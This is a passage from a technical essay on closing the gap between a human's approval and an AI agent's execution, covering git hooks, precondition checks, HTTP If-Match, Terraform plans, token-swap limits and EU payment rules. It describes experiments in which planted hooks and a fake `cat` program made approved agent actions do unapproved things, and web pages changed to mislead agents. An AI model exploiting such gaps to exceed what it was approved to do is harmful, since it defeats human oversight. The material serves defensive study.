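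For the commit, all seven fields are the same whether or not the repository has the hook. Wang writes the effects of a call as E(c, σ), where c is the call and σ is the state of the environment, including its hooks. The token covers fields of c and nothing in σ, so the guard can't tell the two repositories apart. It stopped only one commit, in a run where the agent had added `&& git status` to the approved text. The guard also misses the extra file read in the test command, because the script that reads the file starts only after the guard has allowed the call.

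A digest of the hook wouldn't have helped either. The hook was there before the approval and didn't change, so a check for changes would have found nothing, as Wang notes.

A command such as `cat`, which normally displays a file, is a name that the system matches to a program by searching a list of folders. Wang put a different program named `cat` in a folder earlier in the list, so the system ran that program instead. In one run, the agent declined to write to a file because it had permission only to read, but the planted program had already written to it.

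These rates come from a single-author draft that Wang had not yet submitted for review. They cover one product and one model, in environments that Wang built to contain these faults, so they don't predict how often the faults occur in real projects. Some also depend on Wang's definition of a failure. Wang counts a rule that still applies the next day as a temporal failure, though a person who clicks "always allow" may well expect it to. The runs weren't fully independent because each began with a summary of an earlier session, so the interval may be too narrow.

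The agent's own account could read the file that held the token's key. The guard blocked six more live runs of the delegation and temporal cases, but none of those runs completed its task, and Wang didn't test whether the token lets legitimate delegation through.

The commit result is convincing despite the small sample because it follows from how Git works. A team can reproduce it in a few minutes by running the same hook in a test repository.

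### Limiting and checking the effects

One defense is to run the action in an environment that limits what else it can do. The agent could commit in a fresh copy of the repository that contains only the approved changes. The hook would still add every changed file, but all of those changes would be approved. A test command could run in a container with only the files it needs and no network access.

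GitHub runs each job it hosts in a clean virtual machine, which it then discards. Its security guide warns that when a company runs jobs on its own machines, malicious code from one job can remain and affect later ones. GitHub's March roadmap also includes plans for a firewall outside the virtual machine, so that even code with full control of the virtual machine couldn't switch the firewall off. Such limits help less with payments, because the payment service needs access to the bank.

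The executing service can also turn off the mechanisms that add effects. For one commit, `git -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null commit -m "wip"` disables all of Git's hooks. The service should build this command itself, since an agent might leave the option out. It should also call programs by absolute path, such as `/usr/bin/git`, to avoid the search that the planted `cat` relied on. Many teams use hooks to check formatting or catch passwords in code, and would have to run those checks elsewhere, such as on the server before a merge.

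If the hooks have to run, the approver can review the result instead of the command. The agent commits to a temporary branch with the hooks running, and the approver sees the full diff, including the scratch notes. The approval specifies that commit's hash, and the service publishes exactly that commit. Wang suggests inspecting hooks and scripts before approval to predict their effects, but did not build such a check. Running them and looking at the result is easier, but this has to happen in a restricted environment because it executes code that nobody has approved. For invoice 1182, the service could show the clerk whether the payment schedule that the template produces has one entry or twelve.

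The last check runs after the action and compares the outcome with the approval. A program can list the files in the new commit and stop if there are more than the reviewer approved. This works well for a commit because the agent can undo it before publishing. A payment is harder to undo. The firm's service can read the order back from the bank and cancel a monthly repeat, but the first payment may already have gone out.

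## Checking prices, records and pages again at execution

A digest of the payload and its files stays the same when the supplier switches banks or a seller raises a price. To catch such changes, the payment service has to record preconditions when it builds the clerk's screen and recheck them at execution.

### When the supplier's record changes

Many systems give each record a version number that rises with every change. Comparing version numbers is simpler than comparing whole records, and it catches changes in fields that nobody thought to check.

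At 10:00 the payment service reads the supplier's record, which is at version 7 and contains the account ending 3317. It also reads invoice 1182, which is at version 3. It builds the clerk's screen from these two records and adds their versions to the payload:

```
"preconditions": {"supplier/204": 7, "invoice/1182": 3}
```

At 10:20 the supplier reports that it has closed the account. A colleague phones to confirm this and enters a new account ending 9054, which moves the record to version 8. The clerk approves the original request at 10:40. The service finds that the record is at version 8 but the payload has version 7, so it makes no payment and sends the clerk a new request that shows both accounts.

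Without the precondition, the result would depend on how the payload names the payee. A payload with the account number would send the money to a closed account. A payload with only the supplier's identifier would send it to the account on record at 10:40, which the clerk never saw. If a fraudster had caused the change, he would get the money.

The service has to read the version together with the data on the screen. If it reads the version only when the clerk clicks, it records version 8 for a screen that shows the old account. The digest also has to cover the version numbers, or a compromised agent could change the 7 to an 8.

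A precondition can also be a specific fact. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* use the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The instructor approves publication on the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz and it is still unpublished. If either condition no longer holds, the program stops, reports what it found and prepares a new request.

Checking facts causes fewer needless refusals than checking versions, but it misses changes to any fact the developer left out of the check. A version check on the supplier's record would block invoice 1182 if somebody corrected the supplier's phone number. The firm could avoid this by keeping a separate version number for the bank details.

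The slides' sample code checks each fact in turn and then publishes the quiz. A student could start the quiz after the last check, so the code leaves a small gap.

### Entity tags in HTTP

HTTP, the protocol that web interfaces use, has a built-in way to make a change conditional. When a server sends a record, it can attach an entity tag (ETag), a label for that version. The program that wants to change the record returns the tag in a header called If-Match. If the tag no longer matches, the server leaves the record alone and replies with error 412. *412 Precondition Failed* gives an example of this kind, which for the supplier's record would look like this:

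```
PUT /suppliers/204 HTTP/1.1
If-Match: "v7"
Content-Type: application/json

HTTP/1.1 412 Precondition Failed
```

Some servers send weak tags, which can stay the same after the data has changed. A reply in *ETags, If-Match and database versions*, a mailing-list thread, notes that RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, requires a strong comparison for If-Match. A weak tag therefore can't protect an update.

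If-Match can't directly protect the payment of invoice 1182, because a tag applies only to the address it came from (Jurkovikj, 2026). The tag `"v7"` belongs to the supplier's record, but the payment goes to a different address, where the server has nothing to compare it with. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, Jurkovikj's individual draft, proposes a separate header that works across addresses, but both sides would have to support it. It is simpler for the firm to keep the version numbers in the payload and have its own service check them.

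Servers can also ignore If-Match. RFC 9110 requires servers to evaluate the header, but Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this requirement applies only to servers that choose to support the header, and that most don't plan to. API Evangelist's *If-Match* counts 76 providers that declare the header in a catalog of 8,764 published interface specifications, although a provider may support it without declaring it.

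A server that ignores the header makes the change anyway, and the agent gets an ordinary success message. Design guidance hosted by Infusionsoft recommends that a server reply with error 400 if it receives a conditional header it doesn't support. Developers can check whether a server enforces the header by sending a deliberately wrong tag, which should make the update fail.

The client may also leave out the If-Match header, which is optional in one interface that Akamai's *Concurrency control* documents. Jurkovikj's draft would have the server refuse requests without the header and return error 428 (Precondition Required).

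A 412 error should cancel the approval, because the usual response to the error is dangerous here. http.dev's *If-Match* advises the program to fetch the current record, apply its change again and resubmit with the new tag. This works for two people editing an article, but an agent that did this with a payment would fetch version 8, update the payload and pay the new account without asking the clerk.

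### Checking and paying in one transaction

The service also has to make sure that nobody changes the supplier's record between the comparison and the payment. Databases offer an operation called compare-and-set, which changes a value only if it still equals an expected one. The payment service can combine this with a lock on the supplier's record:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT iban FROM suppliers
  WHERE id = 204 AND version = 7 FOR UPDATE;
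UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paying', version = 4
  WHERE id = 1182 AND version = 3;
INSERT INTO outgoing_payments (invoice, iban, cents)
  VALUES (1182, 'AT870000000000003317', 485000);
COMMIT;
```

The `SELECT` and the `UPDATE` must each match exactly one row, or the service rolls back the whole transaction. `FOR UPDATE` locks the supplier's row until the transaction ends, so a colleague who tries to save new bank details in the meantime has to wait.

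The bank transfer happens after the commit, which leaves a gap of perhaps a few seconds. Keeping the row locked during the call to the bank would close the gap on the firm's side, but a slow response from the bank would block everyone who needs to edit the supplier's record. A less disruptive option is for the editing screen to refuse new bank details while the supplier has a payment in progress.

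A version number is useful only if every program that changes the record also raises the number. Jurkovikj's draft names some programs that developers may forget, including scheduled jobs, data migrations and administrator tools. If a nightly import overwrites bank details and leaves the version at 7, the check passes and the firm pays the old account. A database trigger that raises the number on every update prevents this.

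Some platforms protect against simultaneous changes automatically. Salesforce's *OCAPI Optimistic Locking* describes an online-shop system in which a transaction fails if another program changes the same object while it runs, and customers can't turn this off. But that wouldn't protect the clerk if the payment request first read the supplier's record at 10:40, because the request would start from version 8 and nothing would change while it ran.

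### Kubernetes and Terraform

Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, stores a `resourceVersion` with every object. If the version in an update differs from the stored one, Kubernetes rejects the update (support.tools, *kubernetes apply client side vs server side*). An approval step should save the version that the reviewer saw and send it with the update. If a tool instead fetched the latest version just before updating, the update would pass the check even if the object had changed since the review.

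An approval that covers several objects is harder to protect. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the usual update commands handle one object each, with no transaction across them. If a reviewer approves changes to three objects and somebody edits one of them before execution, Kubernetes rejects that update but may already have applied the other two, leaving a combination nobody approved. The executing service can make this less likely by checking all three versions before it starts, and it should report a partial result as a failure.

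By default, Kubernetes also drops any field it doesn't recognize and sends only a warning, so a misspelled setting can appear on the approver's screen and never take effect. Setting `fieldValidation` to `Strict` makes Kubernetes reject the request instead.

Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from configuration files, can save a plan of its changes for a person to review and run later. It records everything it manages in a state file and labels each snapshot of that file with a lineage, which identifies the series of snapshots, and a serial, a number that rises with each new one. A saved plan contains both labels, according to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, on the forum of Terraform's developer, HashiCorp. Terraform refuses to run the plan if either label differs from the latest snapshot's. It also refuses if the configuration's external dependencies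 have changed, as in an error message that Satish B (2026) posted in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply with Github actions*.

The check on the serial can refuse a plan when nothing relevant has changed. The user who started the HashiCorp thread ran two workflows in parallel on a shared configuration. The run that finished first changed nothing, but it still made the other's saved plan stale. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on the forum, suggests comparing the old and new plans as text. An approval step could show the reviewer that comparison so they don't have to reread the whole plan.

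The check can also miss real changes. If somebody opens a firewall by hand in the cloud provider's console after the review, the serial stays the same because Terraform didn't make the change, so the saved plan still counts as current. IBM's *New Feature* notes that Terraform has reported such outside changes in new plans since version 0.15.4. Comparing a fresh plan made just before execution with the approved one would therefore catch the open firewall.

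### Buying at a quoted price

The firm can't lock a price in another company's system, but the seller can hold it. A quote is a price that the seller promises to honor until a stated time, under an identifier. Suppose the firm owes an American supplier USD 5,000, and its agent has to buy the dollars from a currency provider. At 10:00 the provider returns an offer:

```
quote:    Q-58213
buy:      USD 5,000.00
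pay:      EUR 4,600.00
expires:  11:00
```

The clerk's screen shows the price and expiry time, and the digest covers all four lines. At 10:40 the payment service tells the provider to execute Q-58213. The provider looks up its own record of the quote and charges EUR 4,600.00, whatever the market rate is by then. After 11:00 the provider refuses to execute the quote. The payment service then has to get a new one and, unless the new price is within the tolerance, ask the clerk again.

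If the provider doesn't offer quotes, the service requests the current price at 10:40, gets EUR 4,600.00 and orders the dollars. If the rate moves between the price request and the order, the firm pays the new price even though its check passed. The ticket test by Jiang and colleagues has the same gap. In that test, the purchase page that follows the click doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no second chance to notice it.

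An instruction to buy at the quoted price or fail closes the gap because the seller, who controls the price, checks it as part of the sale. A maximum price works similarly with sellers that don't give quotes but accept a limit with the order, and token exchanges rely on such limits.

The seller carries the risk of price changes while a quote is valid, so it has a reason to make quotes expire quickly. A 60-second quote will have expired if the clerk answers after 40 minutes. The application can request the quote when the clerk opens the page and show the time remaining. Or the clerk can approve a maximum price, and the service can accept any quote at or below it.

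Before relying on quotes, developers should test what happens when one expires. Some sellers might fill the order at the current price, which would bring back the gap. Developers should also check what the quote covers, since a seller might hold the price without reserving the item, or leave out taxes and fees.

### The first measurements

Lilienthal and Hong were the first to study these gaps in agents based on language models. They started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kodathala and colleagues also used. They removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then tested three defenses, one for each stage of an agent's work:

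- Prompt rewriting: a model rewords the user's request so that the check becomes part of the action. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes an instruction to open the file only if it exists at that moment.
- Monitoring: GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all the tools and marks the pairs in which one call could check something that a later call relies on. A monitor then watches for these pairs while the agent runs.
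- Fusing: the monitor replaces a marked pair with one combined tool.

Prompt rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The researchers suggest that the requests were so explicit that the model had little choice of plan. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced. It used only the tools' descriptions, whereas the researchers also considered the request and the plan when they labeled the tasks.

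With all three defenses, vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five, which could be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. The 12% figure may count only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, most of the vulnerable runs are missing from both figures.

Fusing made the interval very short but didn't add a precondition. In one of the published logs, the agent reads a web page and writes a post, and the monitor then swaps in a tool called `get_and_post_webpage`. The text is already finished, so reading the page again can't change it, and the log shows no comparison between the two readings. A precondition would compare them and stop the post if they differed.

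### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues studied a shorter interval, between an agent's view of a web page and its next click. Their defense checks the page before every action instead of trying to predict which actions are risky.

They built a benchmark called DynWeb with nine artificial pages and added five cases on real websites. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changes, for example when a subscription pop-up covers the button the agent is about to click. In seven, the data changes, such as a ticket price or the number of items in stock. In the other two, a login code or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) expires. The table shows how many cases led each agent to act on outdated information:

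| Agents | Layout | Data | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| computer-use-demo, openai-cua-sample-app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S, Midscene | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

The three agents in the top row choose an element in the page's code, such as a particular button. If a pop-up covers the button, they still act on it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. The other seven click at screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there at that moment. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's code but still clicks by coordinates, and it failed like the others. Choosing elements doesn't help when the price changes, because the purchase button itself hasn't changed.

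The cases differ in how much harm they would do. Buying the $700 ticket would cost the user money. When a login code expires, the server refuses it, so the agent fails to log in but does nothing the user didn't want. In two of the real-world cases, an agent counts as vulnerable if it reports a slightly old share or Bitcoin price, which is hard to avoid when prices change every few seconds.

The researchers added their defense to openai-cua-sample-app, which had failed in all 14 cases. The defense uses two standard browser functions, one to record changes to the page's content and the other to record changes to the size of its elements. If either records a change, the defense cancels the click and alerts the user. The researchers ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong.

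| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases that failed without the defense | 14 of 14 |
| Cases that failed with only a warning in the agent's instructions | No measurable improvement |
| Cases that failed with the defense | 0 of 14 |
| Time left between the check and the click | About 0.13 seconds, against about 10 seconds of planning |
| Delay added per action | Less than 0.05 seconds |
| Attacks timed to hit the remaining window | 2 of 1,000 at a fixed time, 3 of 1,000 at random times |

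The warning didn't help because the model still chose its action from an old view of the page. The defense's score of zero includes every run in which it canceled the action, and the paper doesn't report how often it canceled harmless actions. The researchers acknowledge that advertisements and other routine updates can cause needless alerts. A defense that canceled everything would also score zero, so a team should count how many ordinary tasks its agent still completes.

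To estimate the remaining risk, the researchers assume that planning takes between a and b seconds, with every value equally likely, and that w seconds pass between the check and the click. An attacker who schedules one change to the page then has at most a w/(b − a) chance of success. With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and w = 0.13, that is 2.6%. The measured rate was about a tenth of that, which suggests that the model overestimates the risk from attackers who guess the time.

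An attacker may not have to guess when to change a web page. The page's code can detect mouse movements, so an agent that moves the pointer before it clicks could reveal when to make the change. Borisov and colleagues defeated repeated file checks in a similar way, by tracking the program's progress. The stress test didn't include this strategy, so the 0.2% and 0.3% figures are not upper limits for a capable attacker.

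The defense also detects only changes that reach the browser. If a shop raises a price on its server without updating the page, the defense records no change and the agent buys. A quote would prevent this because the shop itself checks the price.

This check also doesn't suit an approval that takes 40 minutes. On a page with rotating advertisements, the software would record a change within seconds and cancel the approved action every time. For a purchase that needs approval, the agent can instead save the few values the approver relied on, such as the item, price and delivery date, then reload the page after the approval and check that they still match. The page check can then cover the last seconds before the click.

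Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by letting an agent submit a click with a precondition, such as a digest of the button's relevant attributes. The browser would click only if the precondition still held, much as If-Match works for HTTP requests. Browsers don't yet offer this.

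## Price limits and deadlines in token swaps

Jiang and colleagues want browsers to accept a click with a condition attached. Token exchanges on blockchains already accept conditional trades. The user signs a request that states the minimum amount they will accept and a deadline. The program that makes the trade checks both as it runs, and the trade doesn't happen if either condition fails.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding transactions in batches called blocks. A decentralized exchange is a program on a blockchain that trades tokens from a shared pool, so no seller can promise to hold a price. Every trade changes the price, and other trades can happen after a user signs a transaction but before a block includes it.

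### The constant-product rule

Uniswap is a widely used decentralized exchange. In its version 2, the balances of the two tokens in a pool, multiplied together, must stay constant during a trade, apart from fees. Coin Metrics (2023) shows how the 0.3% fee enters the calculation: the pool prices the trade as if the user had sent only 99.7% of the input. If the pool holds x of the token the user sells and y of the token the user buys, then selling an amount a returns:

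```
output = y × 0.997a / (x + 0.997a)
```

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 3,000,000 USDC, a token worth about one dollar. The pool's price is 3,000 USDC per ETH. A user who sells 30,000 USDC gets 1,000 × 29,910 / 3,029,910, or about 9.872 ETH.

At the pool's price, 30,000 USDC would buy 10 ETH, but the quote is 9.872 ETH. The fee accounts for 0.030 ETH of the difference. The other 0.098 ETH is price impact, the ETH the user loses because their own trade moves the price. Slippage is any change in price between the quote and the trade's execution.

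A slippage limit is measured from the quote, which already includes price impact, so it doesn't protect the user from that impact. If the pool were a tenth as large, the quote would be 9.066 ETH and price impact would cost the user about USD 2,700. Even a very strict slippage limit would allow that trade.

### Minimum output and deadline

Uniswap's *Swaps* describes three limits that most applications set for the user. A minimum output applies when the user sells a fixed amount, and a maximum input applies when the user buys a fixed amount. A deadline applies to both. For the example, the signed instruction would contain:

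```
sell:            30,000 USDC
minimum output:  9.822 ETH
recipient:       the user's account
deadline:        10:20:00
```

The user chose a limit of 0.5%, and the application converted it to a minimum output amount before the user signed. The exchange calculates the actual output and compares it with that minimum in the same transaction as the trade, so the price can't change between the check and the trade. If the output is too low, the blockchain undoes everything except the network fee.

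| Slippage limit | Minimum output | Most the user can lose against the quote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.822 ETH | About USD 148 |
| 5% | 9.378 ETH | About USD 1,481 |

nchondromatidis explains that in version 2, the router enforces these limits. The router is a separate program that passes trades to the pools. The pool checks only its own balances, so an agent that calls a pool directly has no minimum output unless its developer adds one.

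Applications should calculate the limits in ordinary code, not with a language model. Ethereum programs write amounts as whole numbers, so 9.822 ETH becomes 9,822 followed by fifteen zeros. A model that leaves out one zero sets the minimum at about 0.98 ETH. *Intent2Tx* (2026), a benchmark in which language models turn requests into Ethereum transactions, lists imprecise numbers among the models' errors.

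### Why traders use up a loose limit

Many transactions wait in a public queue where anyone can read them, including their limits. In a sandwich attack, a trader buys the same token just before the user does and sells it just after. On the example swap with a 5% limit, it works like this:

1. The attacker sees the waiting swap and buys ETH with 78,440 USDC, which raises the price.
2. The user's swap runs at the higher price and returns 9.378 ETH, exactly the minimum.
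3. The user's purchase raises the price further, and the attacker sells the ETH for about 79,490 USDC.

The attacker gains about USD 1,050 before network fees. With a 0.5% limit, the attacker could spend only 7,577 USDC in the first step and would gain about USD 105. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) shows that the attacker's profit rises with the size of the first purchase up to a peak. If the price reaches the user's limit before that peak, the attacker profits most by pushing it exactly to the limit. In the example pool, the peak lies beyond a purchase of USD 1 million, so the attacker would push the price all the way to either limit.

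Small trades in large pools are safer because the attacker pays the 0.3% fee twice and loses money unless the user's trade moves the price by more than about 0.6%. In the example pool, a sale of about 9,000 USDC moves the price that much.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack from May 10, 2025. A user swapped 0.83 ETH for a token called RATO and received 157.4 million tokens, 5.8% fewer than the 167.1 million they would have received without the attack. The attacker took in about USD 128. If the user had limited the price change to 1% from the earlier price, the swap would have failed.

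A tighter limit makes more swaps fail because prices also move without an attacker. If the price changes at random while the swap waits, with a standard deviation of 0.3%, about 5% of swaps would fail with a 0.5% limit and about 37% with a 0.1% limit. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) describes the setting as a trade-off between price protection and reliable execution. Uniswap's *Pricing* gives the default limit as 0.5%.

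An agent shouldn't loosen the price limit on its own when a swap fails. If it retries at 1%, then 3%, then 5%, the user has in effect approved a 5% limit without seeing it.

### Measured losses

Anyone can read the trades on a blockchain, so researchers can measure how often traders exploit these limits. LCX, citing CoinDesk, puts the cost to Ethereum traders at about USD 60 million a year, with 60,000 to 90,000 attacks a month between November 2024 and October 2025. But *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of the research group Flashbots, found that a few errors can dominate such totals. In March 2026, a public dashboard recorded a USD 1.79 million loss on a swap of USD 1.44 because it had vastly overvalued a nearly worthless token. In the post's analysis, correcting three such cases lowered the average loss per attacked trade from USD 98 to about USD 22.

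Users can avoid the public queue by sending transactions privately to the companies that assemble blocks. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, confirmed attacks on 123,030 public and 3,126 private transactions in November and December 2024. By their counts, attackers hit roughly 1 in 30 public swaps and 1 in 2,800 private ones. Private sending probably accounts for only part of this difference, because many private swaps come from professional traders who are harder to exploit. Victims of the private attacks lost USD 409,237 in total, with a median of USD 26.85 and a maximum of USD 2,744.69.

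Mancino and Rezzoli counted only attacks that fit within a single block. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, also looked for attacks spread over several blocks. They studied swaps on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, counting only those with some protection against these attacks, such as private sending.

| Blockchain | Attacks on protected swaps | Attackers' profit after fees |
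|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | USD 345,185,014 |
| Tron | 38,567 | USD 642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | USD 254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | USD 2,416 |
| Arbitrum, Monad | 0 | None |

These are attackers' profits, and victims lose more. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, attackers kept about 72% of what their victims lost. The researchers counted only traders with at least 100 such attacks, most of them profitable, because ordinary trading can look like a sandwich. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) reports that on several networks that process transactions for Ethereum, the median sandwich-like pattern lost money, which suggests that most weren't attacks.

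The protected swaps leaked in several ways. On Ethereum, 63% of the victims' transactions had passed through services that show private swaps to selected traders, who bid for the right to trade after them. On Solana, victims were concentrated among users of a few trading applications. One of these, Axiom, had set an anti-front-running flag on 98.5% of its users' attacked transactions since the flag was introduced, but the flag covers only one of the routes a transaction can take to a block.

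On Base, three accounts sold similar amounts about every two minutes, more than 230 times, and an attacker bought just before the next sale was due. The attacker probably didn't need to see any waiting transactions, and gained only about USD 206 before fees. An agent that buys the same amount on a fixed schedule creates the same pattern, and sending its swaps privately wouldn't hide it. A tight minimum output would still cap the loss.

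### How often swaps fail

Builders often assemble several candidate versions of the next block, and *Becoming Immutable* (2025) compares what happened to the same transactions in each. Of 717 user swaps, 34 (4.7%) succeeded in some versions and failed in others. This doesn't quite match the paper's statement elsewhere that 96.7% of user swaps never fail. On either figure, failures are rare but concentrated in a few swaps, with 1.1% of user swaps failing in more than 80% of the versions that contained them.

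Other networks have many more failed swaps, but these counts are weak evidence about users. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that swaps made up over 80% of failed transactions on Arbitrum, Optimism and Unichain, and that many seemed to come from bots trading on price differences. *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025) lists unmet price or profit conditions among ten causes of failure on Solana, including cases where the sender allowed no slippage.

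These studies don't record which limit each user chose, so they can't show how many failures a 0.5% limit causes compared with a 1% limit. An application can measure this from its own records.

### Deadlines that never expire

A minimum output can become too loose if the price moves in the user's favor. Suppose the price of ETH falls to USD 2,500 while the example swap is stuck. The user should receive about 11.83 ETH, but the signed minimum is still 9.822 ETH. An attacker could take up to 2 ETH, worth about USD 5,000. A deadline of 10:20 prevents this because the exchange rejects the swap in any block after 10:20.

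The exchange compares a swap's deadline with the timestamp recorded in the block that includes the swap. Some programs that trade on a user's behalf set the deadline to that same timestamp when they run. The check then compares the timestamp with itself, so it passes even if the swap was stuck until the next day.

The sample code in Uniswap's *Single Swaps* sets the deadline this way. Uniswap describes the code as a learning example that isn't ready for production, and warns about the minimum output, which the sample sets to zero, but not about the deadline. A helper function in Trading Strategy's *uniswap_v2.swap* has a different fault with the same effect. Its default deadline is 9223372036854775808 in seconds, which is hundreds of billions of years away.

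The user's software has to choose the deadline before the user signs, and the signature has to cover it. A developer reviewing a trading program should therefore trace the deadline back to its source, because a deadline taken from the timestamp of the block that executes the swap will never have passed.

### Minimums taken from a bad price

The minimum output fails in the same way if the program calculates it during the swap. After the attacker's first purchase in the example, the pool quotes 9.378 ETH. A program that reads this price and subtracts 0.5% gets a minimum of 9.331 ETH, and the swap passes. The attacker could push the price much further, and the minimum would fall too. Uniswap therefore advises developers to take the expected price from outside the transaction. For example, the user's application can read the market price before the user signs.

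Some programs set no minimum output for a swap. Zellic's *No slippage limit set in Uniswap swap*, from an audit of the blockchain ZetaChain, describes an automatic swap for paying network fees that accepted any amount of output. Nobody reviews such a swap when it runs, so the limit has to be in the code.

A minimum set before signing also doesn't protect the user if the quote itself is bad. On March 12, 2026, a user of the lending service Aave swapped USD 50.4 million of a dollar token for about USD 36,000 of the AAVE token through the trading service CoW Swap, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026). DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* reports that the quote on the user's screen already offered fewer than 140 AAVE for USD 50 million. Any minimum based on that quote would have been even lower, so it couldn't have stopped the trade.

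CoW Swap and Aave explain the quote differently. According to ForkLog's summary of CoW Swap's account, three solvers had offered better prices, the best worth about USD 5 million, but an outdated limit on how much computing a trade could use filtered those offers out. Aave blames a shortage of AAVE for sale and notes that the user had ticked a box accepting a 99.9% price impact. Both explanations can be true, since even the best offer would have lost about 90% of the money.

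Aave responded with a feature that blocks swaps with a price impact above 25%. A block is better than a warning because it doesn't depend on a user reading a checkbox on a phone. An application needs to compare the quote with an outside market price before showing it to the user, and to compare the result with the quote at execution. For the example swap, the application could refuse to offer any quote below 9.7 ETH, which is 3% below the market price.

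### Token allowances

An exchange needs a user's permission to take tokens from their account. The user gives it by recording an allowance in the program that manages the token, which lets a named program, called the spender, take up to a stated amount. The spender can use the allowance in several parts. In ERC-20, the basic token standard on Ethereum, an allowance has no expiry date and doesn't specify a purpose.

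Changing an allowance creates a race. Suppose a user has allowed a program to spend 100 USDC and wants to reduce this to 50:

1. The user sends a transaction that sets the allowance to 50.
2. The spender sees it waiting, pays a higher network fee to go first, and takes 100 USDC.
3. The user's transaction runs and sets the allowance to 50.
4. The spender takes another 50 USDC.

The user meant to allow 50 and had never allowed more than 100, but the spender took 150. In general, changing an allowance from N to M can let the spender take N + M.

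The usual remedy is to set the allowance to zero, wait for the blockchain to confirm this, check how much the spender has taken, and only then set the new amount. If the user's software skips the check, the spender can still take 100 before the first change and 50 after the second. Some tokens instead offer a function that subtracts from the current allowance. In the example, subtracting 50 would fail if the spender had already taken all 100, so the allowance would stay at zero.

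It's safer to give each trade its own allowance. The Uniswap sample allows exactly the amount of the swap, and when a purchase costs less than its maximum, the program resets the leftover allowance to zero. In June 2026, the operator of jaredfromsubway.eth, a well-known sandwich-trading bot, lost more than USD 7.5 million because of allowances left open. According to LCX, the attacker tested trades that immediately used up the bot's allowances, then designed trades that left them open, and later used the open allowances to empty the bot's accounts.

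An allowance can't express a limit such as "10 USDC a day for cloud services". *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes putting such rules in a separate program on the blockchain, which would require the user's manual approval for anything above the limit.

### Signed permits

A permit, defined in a later Ethereum standard called ERC-2612, lets the user grant an allowance by signing a message. The spender can submit it together with the swap, so the user doesn't need to send a separate transaction first. The message contains:

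```
owner, spender, value, nonce, deadline
```

The token's program checks the signature and the deadline, and accepts the permit only if its nonce is the next one for that owner. It then raises the nonce, so nobody can use the same permit again. The signature uses the format from EIP-712, which ties it to one token on one blockchain.

The deadline limits when somebody can submit the permit, but not how long the resulting allowance lasts. A permit for 30,000 USDC with a ten-minute deadline can create an allowance that stays open for years if the spender doesn't use it. A permit also replaces the old allowance with a new one, as an ordinary approval does, so the race between the old value N and the new value M remains. An approval screen should show a permit's amount and spender as prominently as a payment's, because signing costs no gas but can still let the spender take the tokens.

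### Using these limits for other approvals

Other orders can include limits in the same way, as long as the executing service checks them as part of the trade. For the currency purchase in the previous section, the clerk could approve a maximum of EUR 4,623 (0.5% above the quoted EUR 4,600), valid until 11:00. The payment service would send both limits with the order.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a more general version, in which the user states only the result, such as receiving at least a certain amount of a token by a certain time, and solvers compete to achieve it. This suits agents, since the user doesn't have to approve each technical step. But CoW Swap's solvers already worked this way in March, and the limits on the USD 50 million order set the worst terms on which they could fill it.

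The counterparty may also push the price up to the limit, as sandwich traders do. A currency provider that sees a maximum of EUR 4,623 could charge exactly that, even if the market price is EUR 4,600. If the provider gives a binding quote, the payment service can check it against the maximum without revealing the maximum.

The other side may also make an approved trade fail on purpose. Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, matches bets on its own servers and settles them later on a blockchain. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) found that in 52.5% of failed settlements, a balance was too low by the time of settlement, and in another 39.5%, the recipient's account rejected the tokens. It also found that some participants caused failures deliberately, which a trader could do to back out of a bet that had turned bad. The firm can protect itself by choosing providers that reserve the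 money when they accept an order.

Developers can test the limits by sending two small orders that should fail, one with a minimum output above the current quote and one with a deadline in the past. If either goes through, the executing service isn't enforcing the limit shown to the approver.

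## Payment codes tied to amount and payee

A token exchange enforces the limits the user signed, and banks in the European Union have to do something similar for the amount and payee of an online payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must apply strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. This means checking at least two of three things: something the payer knows (a PIN), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). A successful check produces an authentication code. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the detailed rules.

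### What the regulation requires

Article 5 of the regulation covers payments made remotely and calls its rule dynamic linking. It has four requirements:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The bank accepts the code only for that amount and that payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

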